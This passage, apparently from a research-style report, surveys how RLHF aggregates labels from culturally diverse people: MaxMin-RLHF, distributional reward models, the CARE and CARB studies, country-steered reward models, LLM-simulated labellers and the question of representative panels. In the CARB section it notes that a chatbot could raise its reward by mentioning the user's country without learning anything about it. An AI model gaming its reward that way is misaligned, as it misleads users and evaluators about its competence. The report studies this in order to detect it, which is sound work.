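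The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected a real local outlook, but the study includes only a few examples. Many people also accepted both the winner and the runner-up, so losing the runner-up may have mattered little to them.

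Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. An ordinary reward model would give two similarly popular answers similar scores rather than simply discard the less popular one, and the penalty's strength would then determine how often the chatbot used each. The study's main point still holds. Recruiting a diverse group does not preserve its range of views if the aggregation rule keeps only one.

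### Putting the worst-off group first

Pluralistic alignment means tuning a model to serve people whose values conflict. One approach is to judge a chatbot by its least satisfied group of users. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first trained a single reward model on labels from two simulated groups. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first was 72%.

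Their method trains a separate reward model for each group without being told who belongs where. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their new members, and repeats. After four rounds it had sorted everyone correctly. It then trains one chatbot, with each step aimed at whichever group is currently worst off:

maximise the smallest of (group 1's reward, group 2's reward, …)

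In one test, the MaxMin-RLHF chatbot's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Standard RLHF with ten times as many labellers from the first group as from the second scored 55% and 45%. Standard RLHF on evenly split labels is a fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from an even split. The evenly split version scored 56% and 52%, and with only 50 test prompts, its gap with MaxMin-RLHF could be chance. GPT-4 simulated the labellers and judged the results, and the preferences were not cultural. Real people would probably be much harder to sort into groups.

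The method's main drawback is that it ignores group size. Suppose secular and religious users each value their own kind of answer at 1 and the other kind at 0. Leaving the penalty aside, the worst-off group does best when the chatbot gives each answer half the time, whether the minority is 40% of users or 1%. The developer also has to assume that a point of reward is worth the same to both groups.

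### Predicting the disagreement

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. Their reward model might give a bland reply and a divisive one the same average score of 5, but it would show that opinions of the divisive one vary far more.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that judged each answer by the low end of its predicted range of scores did so for 13%. It predicted which answers people found helpful with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

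The labellers in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, not because they came from different cultures. Judging answers by their lowest likely score makes sense when low scores signal harm. For the bereaved user, this method would favour the compromise over both the prayer and the purely secular reply, because each of those disappoints somebody. A developer who predicts disagreement can see where people differ, but still has to decide whose view to follow.

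### Different answers for different people

A chatbot that can give different people different answers doesn't have to choose between their preferences. In a small controlled test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), learning each group's preferences separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. It also narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

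People belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of which would have very few labellers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single model that takes all of a user's groups into account. It guarantees each group a result close to the best that can be guaranteed from preference comparisons. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's choice of coffee could have been 28% better on average.

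To use this method, a developer has to know which groups each person belongs to, both in training and when the chatbot answers. Small groups also require more labellers. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of users needs a pool of labellers 50 times as large as one that makes up half. Knowing someone's group may also reveal little about their values. People vary widely within countries, so a chatbot that offered every Indian user a prayer would often be wrong.

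Personalisation goes further and learns what each person wants. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes an answer by a set of features that are the same for everyone, and a person by how much weight they give each feature:

person's reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The features might include warmth, bluntness and references to faith. The study investigates whether a model can infer the weights a new person gives these features from a few of their choices, which would avoid training a separate model for each person. If this worked perfectly, every bereaved user would get the kind of answer they prefer, compared with 60% when everyone gets the secular answer.

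*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that some people are in the minority in several ways at once, for example in how formal, detailed and direct they want a reply to be. An averaged chatbot suits them badly in every respect. But a few choices about travel plans may reveal nothing about what someone wants when they are grieving. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. PRISM's participants were lukewarm about having a chatbot reflect their values, so a developer shouldn't assume that everyone wants this. It might be simpler for the chatbot to ask the bereaved user whether faith is a comfort to them.

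### When disagreement is error or harm

The same 60/40 split could arise if every labeller thought the secular answer was better but 40% of the labels were mistakes. Giving the secular answer 98% of the time would then be right, because the split would reflect only labelling errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling labels works well when such errors are random and affect all answers alike, because the reward model then ranks the answers by their true average value.

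The 2023 blog post *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory* describes Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 statistical model, which can correct for careless labellers. It estimates how accurate and how biased each labeller is, then infers the answer that best explains all the labels. Because the model assumes one true answer, it could treat members of a religious minority who label consistently as poor labellers and reduce their influence further. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, allows for several true answers, each held by a different group. It could help separate people who share an outlook from people who click at random, provided that each person labels enough of the same items.

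Some minority preferences are sincere but harmful. A few labellers might consistently reward insults aimed at women, and a method that puts the worst-off group first would try to satisfy them. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point about strength of feeling, warning that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Majorities can also have harmful preferences, and averaging does not protect against those.

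No aggregation rule can distinguish labellers who want a prayer from labellers who want an insult, because the reward model receives both preferences only as minority choices. Developers have to exclude the insults through the labelling guidelines or by removing those labels before training. The same methods can also exclude legitimate views. China's draft labelling rules, for example, exclude criticism of the Communist Party.

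## Does feedback from more cultures make a chatbot more sensitive to them?

Feedback from native speakers can make a chatbot better at answering questions about their culture, even when only a handful of people give it. There is much less evidence that such feedback brings a chatbot closer to people's values, partly because few tests measure this. Language models that imitate labellers from a particular group are not yet a good replacement for real ones.

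### What nine labellers taught four models

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. About two-thirds are about the culture of the language they are written in, and the rest are about other cultures. The questions cover foods and other things particular to a culture, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and proverbs and slang. One is whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names.

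Nine language models answered the questions. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers then ranked the answers by how culturally appropriate they were, and rated each from 1 to 10. The Chinese and Arab labellers were international students, and the Japanese labellers were graduates who had lived abroad. When other native speakers rated a sample of the answers, their agreement with the first group was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is far higher than the agreement in D3CODE on offensive comments, probably because Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial subjects.

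The researchers trained four models with DPO, separately for each language, using the highest-rated answer to each question as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture on a scale of 1 to 10 by comparing them with people's answers. The table shows the average scores before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
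|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, but only one rose by 0.6 points or more. The researchers also checked general ability in Llama, and it barely changed. Llama's score on an English general-knowledge test stayed at about 69%, and its scores on similar tests in Arabic and Chinese changed by no more than 0.3 points.

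Guo and colleagues conclude that models with strong existing knowledge of a culture benefit most. Mistral fits this pattern, since it had little knowledge and improved little. But Llama started with far less knowledge of China than Gemma or Qwen and gained more than twice as much. A more cautious reading is that labels help a model use its existing knowledge but add little new knowledge. The ordinary version of Llama scored 2.63 on the Japanese questions, while a version with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69. Adding CARE's labels raised the second version's score by only another 0.32.

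The study also tested whether a mixture of cultures helps. With the same number of preference pairs, Llama did best on Chinese and Arab culture when half of its training questions were about other places. The same small groups of native speakers also rated the answers to those questions, so the result suggests a benefit from more varied questions rather than more varied labellers.

### Native feedback against translated feedback

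Translating an English dataset is a cheaper way for developers to get feedback in another language. Guo and colleagues compared CARE with two translated datasets and with HelpSteer3, in which people judged answers to general questions originally written in several languages. The scores below are averages over the four models.

| Training data | Source of the preferences | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
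| None | – | 3.84 | 5.27 |
| OpenOrca, translated | GPT-4's answer always counts as better | 3.99 | 5.11 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | GPT-4's rankings | 4.18 | 5.35 |
| HelpSteer3, original languages | People, on general questions | – | 5.03 |
| CARE | Native speakers, on cultural questions | 4.29 | 5.75 |

CARE did best, but the comparison doesn't prove that native labels are better than translated ones. HelpSteer3 has human labels and untranslated text, yet training on it slightly lowered the Chinese average. Translated UltraFeedback produced about three-quarters of CARE's gain in Arabic, although it had roughly three times as many pairs. The subject of the questions may therefore matter more than the labellers' origin. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people from outside the culture to rate the same CARE answers, then train a model on each set of ratings.

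Translation can still damage the text that labellers judge. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared translations of the preferred answers from UltraFeedback with new answers that a multilingual model wrote to the same prompts. GPT-4 chose the new answers over the translations 56% of the time overall, and about 70% of the time in most languages. Stilted wording makes emotional tone especially hard to judge, because a labeller can't easily tell whether a cold reply was cold in the original.

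The same study is an early attempt to separate local harms from global ones. Native speakers of eight languages each wrote about 900 harmful prompts and marked each harm as global or local. A question about how many laundry capsules a person would have to eat to die counts as global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not be educated counts as local, because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group that the education system has left out. Local harms made up 49% of the Filipino prompts but only 19% of the Arabic ones.

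Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages, using SFT and then DPO. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers fell.

| Harms in the training data | Fall on global harms | Fall on local harms |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 66% | 59% |
| Local only | 78% | 71% |
| Both | 64% | 60% |

Training on local harms worked best for both kinds of harm, which surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation. If the result holds up, a developer would not have to choose between protecting a small community and protecting everyone else. But even in this study, harmful answers to local French prompts became more common after training on both kinds of harm.

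Native speakers influenced only the prompts, because GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair and graded the results. When native speakers checked a sample, they rated 57% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 labelled 31% harmful. After training, native speakers rated 31% harmful and GPT-4 labelled 14%. Both sets of ratings showed harm falling by about half, but native speakers still found about twice as much of it. The researchers describe the agreement as high, which is fair for the improvement but not for the amount of harm that remained.

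### Does a reward model recognise culture or its surface signs?

Labels from many cultures are of limited use if the reward model learns from them to favour answers that mention China or are written in Chinese, whether or not the content is right. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called CARB to check for this.

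CARB tests reward models on 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and four areas: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. The reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the correct answers by giving a strong language model accurate information about the culture, and the wrong ones by giving models information that didn't match the culture. The best reward model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%. Reward models did well on safety and worst on values.

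The researchers then took 300 of the everyday-knowledge questions, in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and altered the answers in four ways. For example, an answer might advise a visitor to bring fruit to a host in China.

| Change to the answer | Example | What a good reward model's score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the key cultural fact | Suggest a clock, which many Chinese people associate with funerals | Fall sharply |
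| Remove the name of the culture | Leave out "in China" | Barely change |
| Translate the answer | Give the same advice in another language | Barely change |
| Rephrase it | Say the same thing in other words | Barely change |

The best reward models broadly reacted more to a false claim than to a missing label, a new language or different wording. The weaker ones did the opposite. A chatbot trained with one of the weaker models could raise its score by mentioning the user's country more often, without learning anything about it. Translation is the least convincing part of the test, since a user who writes in Arabic has good reason to prefer an answer in Arabic.

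To correct the problem, Zhang and colleagues developed Think-as-Locals, a training method for reward models that write out a judgement instead of only producing a score. The model first writes criteria for a good answer in the culture concerned, then picks an answer. Reinforcement learning gives it 1 point for the right choice and takes away 1 for the wrong one. A further reward depends on how much the criteria raise the model's probability of making the right choice, which discourages criteria that sound cultural but don't affect the decision.

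Think-as-Locals raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions from 62.6% to 78.8%. The trained model was also more sensitive to changes in facts and less sensitive to changes in wording. However, a rival method trained on the same data, which included CARE, reached 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the data, and about three points from Think-as-Locals.

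A reward model's CARB score also helps predict how a chatbot trained with it will do on cultural tests. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of one chatbot, then gave the copies three tests of cultural knowledge and answers. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, while scores on a translated test of general quality accounted for less than 10%. CARB's questions about values and everyday knowledge are also translated from English, which is another sign that a question's subject matters more than whether it was translated.

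### Steering a reward model towards one country

Some labels from a country reflect preferences that people share almost everywhere, such as a dislike of invented facts. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to concentrate on the rest. They start with a general reward model and the preference pairs of PRISM participants from one country. They first discard most of the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the participant, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. They then weight the remaining pairs:

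weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β)

Here r is the general model's score, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. When β is 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher. If it scores that answer three points higher, the weight is 0.05, so the country's model learns mainly from mild disagreements.

The table shows how often reward models built on a small OpenAssistant model predicted the choices of new participants from each country.

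| Country | General model | Trained on all the country's pairs | Filtered and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

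Ordinary training on the country's labels produced most of the gain, and the new method added 1.3 points on average. With the larger and more recent Tülu 3 reward model, neither approach helped much. The average was 62.6% before training, 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with weighting alone. Filtering lowered it slightly.

These figures are also based on few people. The study accepted countries with just over 20 participants and set aside 15% of participants for testing, so a country with 30 participants would have only four or five in the test.

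Oh and colleagues give little weight to labels that strongly contradict the general model, arguing that such labels are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. Some are, but others may reflect real differences in values. If the general model scores a secular reply to a bereaved user far above a prayer and a Mexican labeller prefers the prayer, that label gets almost no weight. On test pairs where the general model had disagreed with the country's participants, the filtered and weighted models matched the participants' choices only 28.7% of the time, about the same as after ordinary training. Filtering without weighting raised this to 63.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing.

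All the training data is in English, so the researchers warn against assuming that the models reflect what people would prefer in Spanish in Chile or in Hebrew in Israel. They also warn that treating a country as one culture can hide its minorities, and that a preference isn't authentically Chilean just because it differs from a general model's. Testing each country's model on the other countries could show whether the gains are specific to a country. If the Chilean model predicted Mexicans' choices equally well, its training would have added little that was specific to Chile.

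### Can a language model stand in for a labeller?

Recruiting people from many cultures is slow and expensive, so a developer might instead tell a language model to judge answers as, say, a 60-year-old Filipino woman would. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this by having five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters predict how people with particular traits had rated texts for toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness or emotion. They tried every combination of the traits recorded for the labellers, such as age, race, religion and politics.

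The models usually agreed most with people when the prompt named one to three traits, and never when it named all of them. For toxicity, Mistral's agreement rose from 0.28 with no traits to 0.32 when the prompt named sexual or gender minority status and political affiliation. But for politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits, and adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

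The search partly favours shorter descriptions because eight traits can form 28 pairs but only one full set, so the best pair has 28 chances to do well by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 ways to choose four traits and the peak usually came with fewer than four. A developer would not know which pair to choose without human labels for comparison. The traits that strongly affected people's ratings were not reliably the ones that helped the models.

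Simulated labellers also agree with one another too much. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2 play the labellers of two datasets. One contains tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslims or immigrants in Britain and three people from a Western background. Agreement was 0.35 among the people and 0.58 to 0.81 among the simulated individuals, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The labels given by the persona of a male Muslim migrant most resembled those of two people from the Western group.

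In the other dataset, on abuse of chatbots, a persona called Olivia, a white British woman, was the closest match for seven of the eight human labellers. Six of the eight personas matched nobody. Llama 2 is an old model, and the researchers had only limited information about the real labellers. The Brexit comparison has a further problem, because the task in a sample prompt was to find hate "towards Brexit", while the people had looked for hate speech. Despite these limitations, the results show the main danger, which is that eight simulated labellers can look like a diverse group but mostly repeat one opinion.

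Newer models still have trouble with cultural differences. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate 626 images of food, clothing and buildings. Five American and five Chinese labellers had rated the same images, and they agreed well within each group but not between groups. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience store food with poor quality, while people in China see it as fresh and reliable.

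The models rarely gave low ratings. On images that the Americans rated 2 or below out of 5, at most 24% of a model's ratings were that low, and the most effective American persona raised this only to 27%. Overall, the models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese labellers, mainly because those labellers were more lenient about the disputed images. Showing the models five examples of one group's ratings made the tilt worse.

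AI judges can simulate some communities' ratings much more easily than others'. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) studied AI-generated stories in five African communities. The AI judges' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo representatives (0.82 to 0.89), but for the amaXhosa most judges' correlations were around 0.3. The judges gave stories for the Xichangana community between 60 and 69 points on average, while the community's own representatives gave them 24.5.

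Disagreement within a community explains part of this. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether short conversations showed problems such as stereotyping or political bias. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions, though five people is a small group and a model had adapted the conversations to each country. The best AI judges' agreement with the majorities was about 0.63, and it was highest where people agreed with one another. But the amaXhosa representatives agreed with one another about as much as the Luo representatives did, so the judges' poor results for the amaXhosa must have another cause.

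Even a model judge that matches a group's average may not match any individual in it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) therefore gives a model examples of one labeller's past choices and reasons, not just a description of the person. This might let a developer collect fewer labels from each labeller, but each would still have to provide some. A developer also has to ask people in a community to find out whether a model can judge on their behalf, and models probably do worst for the communities with the fewest people available to check.

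### Knowledge or values?

The studies use the word "culture" for quite different kinds of success.

| Test | How a model does well | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Gives an answer close to a native speaker's | Knowledge of customs and language |
| CARB | Picks the answer with accurate information about the culture | Mostly knowledge, with some questions on national opinion |
| Local harms | Avoids answers that a judge considers harmful | Safety, which requires some local knowledge |
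| PRISM predictions | Predicts which answer a person rated higher | Fit with personal preferences, including style |

The gains are clearest for knowledge. Native speakers could immediately answer only 17% of CARE's Japanese questions about foods, places and similar topics, so a chatbot's high score on these can reflect more knowledge than most Japanese people have. They could answer 87% of the questions about social norms, so a high score on those is better evidence of ordinary cultural competence. Even CARE's questions about opinions have fairly neutral reference answers. For example, a good answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. Guo and colleagues left out questions such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, because people within a culture disagree about them.

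Predicting PRISM participants' choices comes closer to measuring values, but those choices also depend on style and accuracy. Oh and colleagues found that the response pairs their method emphasised often differed in tone or depth of explanation. They came closer to testing values when they compared their reward models with national survey answers in four countries, where the average match rose from 83% to 90%. However, they chose countries where the method had already done well, and the match for Australia fell slightly. They also tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, which don't always reflect the preferences of the reward models used to train them.

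A direct test of fit would be to train a chatbot on a community's feedback, then ask other members of that community to compare its advice with the original chatbot's on questions such as the job offer abroad. The evaluation of PLURAL, the dataset built from values surveys, was fairly close to this test, but the evaluators judged which answer was more typical of their country, and people can recognise advice as typical without wanting it.

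## What would representative labelling require, and who should decide?

A panel of labellers that represented the public would have to be far larger than those in studies so far, and a developer would first have to choose which public it should represent. A larger panel also wouldn't settle whether labellers should apply the developer's standards, report their community's, or make the decision themselves. Some developers now ask the public for help with a chatbot's rules, or train it on a written description of its character. This makes the values easier to inspect, but somebody still has to write and interpret the text.

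### How many labellers would it take?

Suppose the public is evenly split over whether a chatbot should encourage the user with the job offer to go abroad. If a developer asks a random sample of labellers, the result will fall within this margin of the true split about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / number of labellers)

If a population is evenly split on a question, a random sample of 40 labellers, roughly the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A result of 35% or 65% would be unsurprising. With 1,000 labellers, the margin is 3 points. These figures understate the likely error, because contractors on a freelancing site are not a random sample of any country. Hiring more of them reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make them more typical.

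Hearing from particular groups takes many more people. Fifty countries, two genders, four age bands and three levels of education make 1,200 groups. Thirty people in each would mean 36,000 labellers, about ten times as many as Community Alignment had, and the margin of error within each group would still be 18 percentage points. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 385 people per group, or 462,000 in all.

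They would also have to judge the same answers. If all 36,000 labellers judged 10,000 preference pairs, the developer would need 360 million judgements.

Weighting can correct some imbalances more cheaply. Suppose people over 45 make up half the public but only 8 of 40 labellers. The developer can count each older labeller's choice 2.5 times and each younger labeller's 0.625 times. If 6 of the 8 older labellers and 12 of the 32 younger ones prefer a formal answer, its support rises from 45% to 56%. But the weighted result is only about as precise as one from 26 equally weighted people. Weighting also works only if the older people who do online labelling have similar preferences to those who don't.

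A statistical model can help with cells that contain few people or none. It estimates how choices vary with country, gender, age and education, predicts how choices split in each cell, and weights each prediction by the cell's share of the population. This works if patterns in one place also hold in others. If older people prefer formal answers in most countries but not in Brazil, a model fitted to data from few older Brazilians will probably mispredict their choices.

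Quotas guarantee places only for the groups on the developer's list. A developer could fill every quota for the Philippines without hiring anyone from the Badjao, the indigenous people in the earlier example of a local harm. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a random group of 30 people has a 55% chance of including none of its members. Splitting each of the 1,200 cells into five religious categories would raise the number of labellers from 36,000 to 180,000. Recruiting extra people from small groups, then giving their answers less weight in national totals, costs less, but the developer has to know which groups to look for.

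In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) doubt that a panel could ever truly represent the world. A developer therefore has to decide which people and which differences matter most. One option is to represent the chatbot's users, but those who volunteer feedback may differ from other users, who are probably younger and better educated than the public. This would also leave out people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by it, such as the parents of the user with the job offer.

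### What is a label for?

The right sample of annotators depends on what the developer wants from them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the chatbot behaves. The evidence can be about a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or about a community's standards, such as whether its members find a joke offensive.

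| Role of the label | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Error, which the designers can overrule |
| Provide evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Somebody is probably mistaken |
| Provide evidence about a community's standards | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views well | Part of the finding, so keep the percentages |
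| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

Suppose seven of ten labellers call a joke offensive and the designers disagree. If the labels are meant to apply the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them. If the labels are evidence of local standards, the finding is that 70% of the labellers called the joke offensive, and recording only "offensive" would discard the other 30%. If the labellers have the authority to decide by majority vote, the designers have a reason to follow the verdict even though they think it is wrong.

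Coyne argues that hired labellers would have this authority only if they were a random or representative group, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developer agreed to follow their decisions. One objection is that people who work for a company cannot have power over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that supervise the government, and a company could do something similar.

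The accounts also explain why a diverse panel differs from a representative one. To find out how an answer might hurt people, a developer needs labellers with many kinds of experience, including members of very small groups, and their proportions matter little. To measure a community's standards or give its members a fair vote, the developer needs a panel whose proportions roughly match the community's.

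Real projects often give labellers incompatible roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgement, but OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitivities they could judge, which suggests that it also wanted evidence its researchers lacked. Anthropic's 2022 project treated labels mainly as evidence, but staff discussed hard cases with labellers in a shared channel, which mixed the staff's views into the labellers'.

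In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction between instructions that impose one definition and instructions that invite personal interpretations. Disagreement between labellers is noise when they are all meant to apply one definition, but useful information when they are asked for their own interpretations. Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers state which they want, because a labeller told only to reward "harmless" answers can't tell whether to apply company policy, local custom or their own opinion.

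A more serious problem arises when a company presents its labellers as independent experts or representatives of the public but keeps control of the result. Coyne warns that the labellers may then appear responsible for a harmful answer, even though the company made the important decisions. Openly treating labels as an extension of the designers' judgement is less democratic, but it makes clear who is responsible.

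Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each kind of question. People with relevant knowledge would check facts, communities would provide evidence about offence, and a representative body would decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Designers would mostly decide the chatbot's style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks.

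This division works less well for emotional tone. Coyne leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral tone mainly to the designers, but treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a matter of community standards. A developer can't separate these questions when the chatbot is replying to someone who has just lost a parent. The job offer abroad is difficult for a different reason. If reasonable people will always disagree about it, there is no correct answer for labels to reveal, and either the designers or a representative body has to choose the default.

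### The case for more perspectives

González Barman and colleagues argue that a wider range of labellers would improve a chatbot's accuracy as well as its fairness. They draw on social epistemology, the study of how groups produce knowledge. People in different social positions notice different things, and comparing their views can reveal assumptions that none of them would have questioned alone. For example, explanations of primate societies concentrated on males until more women entered the field and drew attention to females' active role.

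The researchers want this variety among the people who write the labelling guidelines as well as those who follow them. They propose a panel that would agree on the guidelines, monitor how labellers apply them and add new viewpoints over time. Labellers who disagree could discuss their reasons and revise their judgements. Another option would be to ask some labellers to judge from a liberal position and others from a conservative one, so that each side checks the other.

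Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, argue that demographic variety among labellers isn't enough because values depend on the situation. Two people may both value fairness but mean different things by it. Even if they agree on its meaning, fairness may require different actions in different settings, such as avoiding loans that borrowers can't repay in lending, or missed diagnoses in medicine. People also rank values differently, for example when free speech conflicts with protection from hate speech.

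Their example of emotional tone shows how a label can lose this information. A labeller under severe stress compares two replies to a request for help with stress, one practical and one sympathetic, and picks the sympathetic one. The training data records a general preference for sympathy, although the same person might want practical advice next week. Recruiting more people from the labeller's country would not correct this mistake.

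Arzberger and colleagues therefore suggest recording labellers' reasons and circumstances, and collecting similar information from users. A chatbot could then adapt to the individual, or look for answers that people with different values can all accept. They acknowledge that looking for shared answers may favour dominant groups or fail when people are deeply divided, while adapting to the individual has the drawbacks of personalisation described earlier.

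The idea is persuasive but hard to carry out. Its proponents acknowledge that a situation involves an almost unlimited number of factors, including mood, religion and personal history, and many users would not want to disclose these. The approach also needs some standard for judging the values it uncovers. Their example is act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, but this is itself a contested universal principle.

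### What should labellers not decide?

A panel that represents a society also represents its prejudices. If most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality, labels that accurately reflect their views could teach a chatbot to treat a gay teenager's feelings as a fault. The chatbot would then be more sensitive to the majority's culture but worse for a vulnerable person within it. González Barman and colleagues think sexist and racist values should not shape the labelling guidelines, even if a varied panel includes people who hold them.

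They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a limit, because many countries already accept it, at least in law. Arzberger and colleagues note that critics regard human rights as an inherently Western idea. Neither point is decisive, because citizens may not share the beliefs their government has endorsed, and people outside the West may accept ideas that began there. The Declaration is also more useful for ruling out abuse than for choosing between reasonable answers. It protects both the family and the right to leave one's country, so it can't settle whether the user should take the job.

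A safety floor is a narrower limit, in which the developer lists things the chatbot must not do, whatever labellers prefer. González Barman and colleagues cite two examples from InstructGPT's guidelines. The guidelines classed a description of how people make a pressure-cooker bomb as highly harmful, which few people anywhere would dispute. They also classed a sentence defending Stalin's precautions against his enemies as potentially harmful, which is closer to a political judgement. As such a list grows, it becomes more like China's state rules for labellers.

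Expertise is another reason not to give everyone an equal say. A larger and more varied pool may contain more people who can't recognise a wrong answer. González Barman and colleagues raise this possibility after describing a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months in 2023. Those figures don't show that feedback caused the fall, but the general concern is reasonable. The researchers suggest giving more weight to people who know the subject.

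Having doctors label the responses would help with the dose of a medicine, but less with how a chatbot should discuss a terminal illness. How directly to give a prognosis depends on what patients and their families expect, and doctors have no special right to decide that for them.

### Asking the public about rules

A developer could consult the public about general principles instead of individual answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them best. In the original version, the developer chooses the principles. Coyne explains that in a variation, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses them, on the grounds that it is representative or has some other source of legitimacy.

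Voting on principles makes a large sample much more practical. If 36,000 people each voted on 50 principles, they would cast 1.8 million votes, whereas if they each judged 10,000 preference pairs, they would make 360 million judgements. But people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone might support "respect the user's family" and still disagree about the job offer. The language model then resolves that disagreement when it applies the principle, without a vote on the specific case.

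OpenAI tried a different approach, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, without asking people to read it. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjective matters. Three of the answers were written to cover different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

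The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The other countries averaged about 37 participants each, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Everyone had to be able to read English, although they could write their explanations in their own language.

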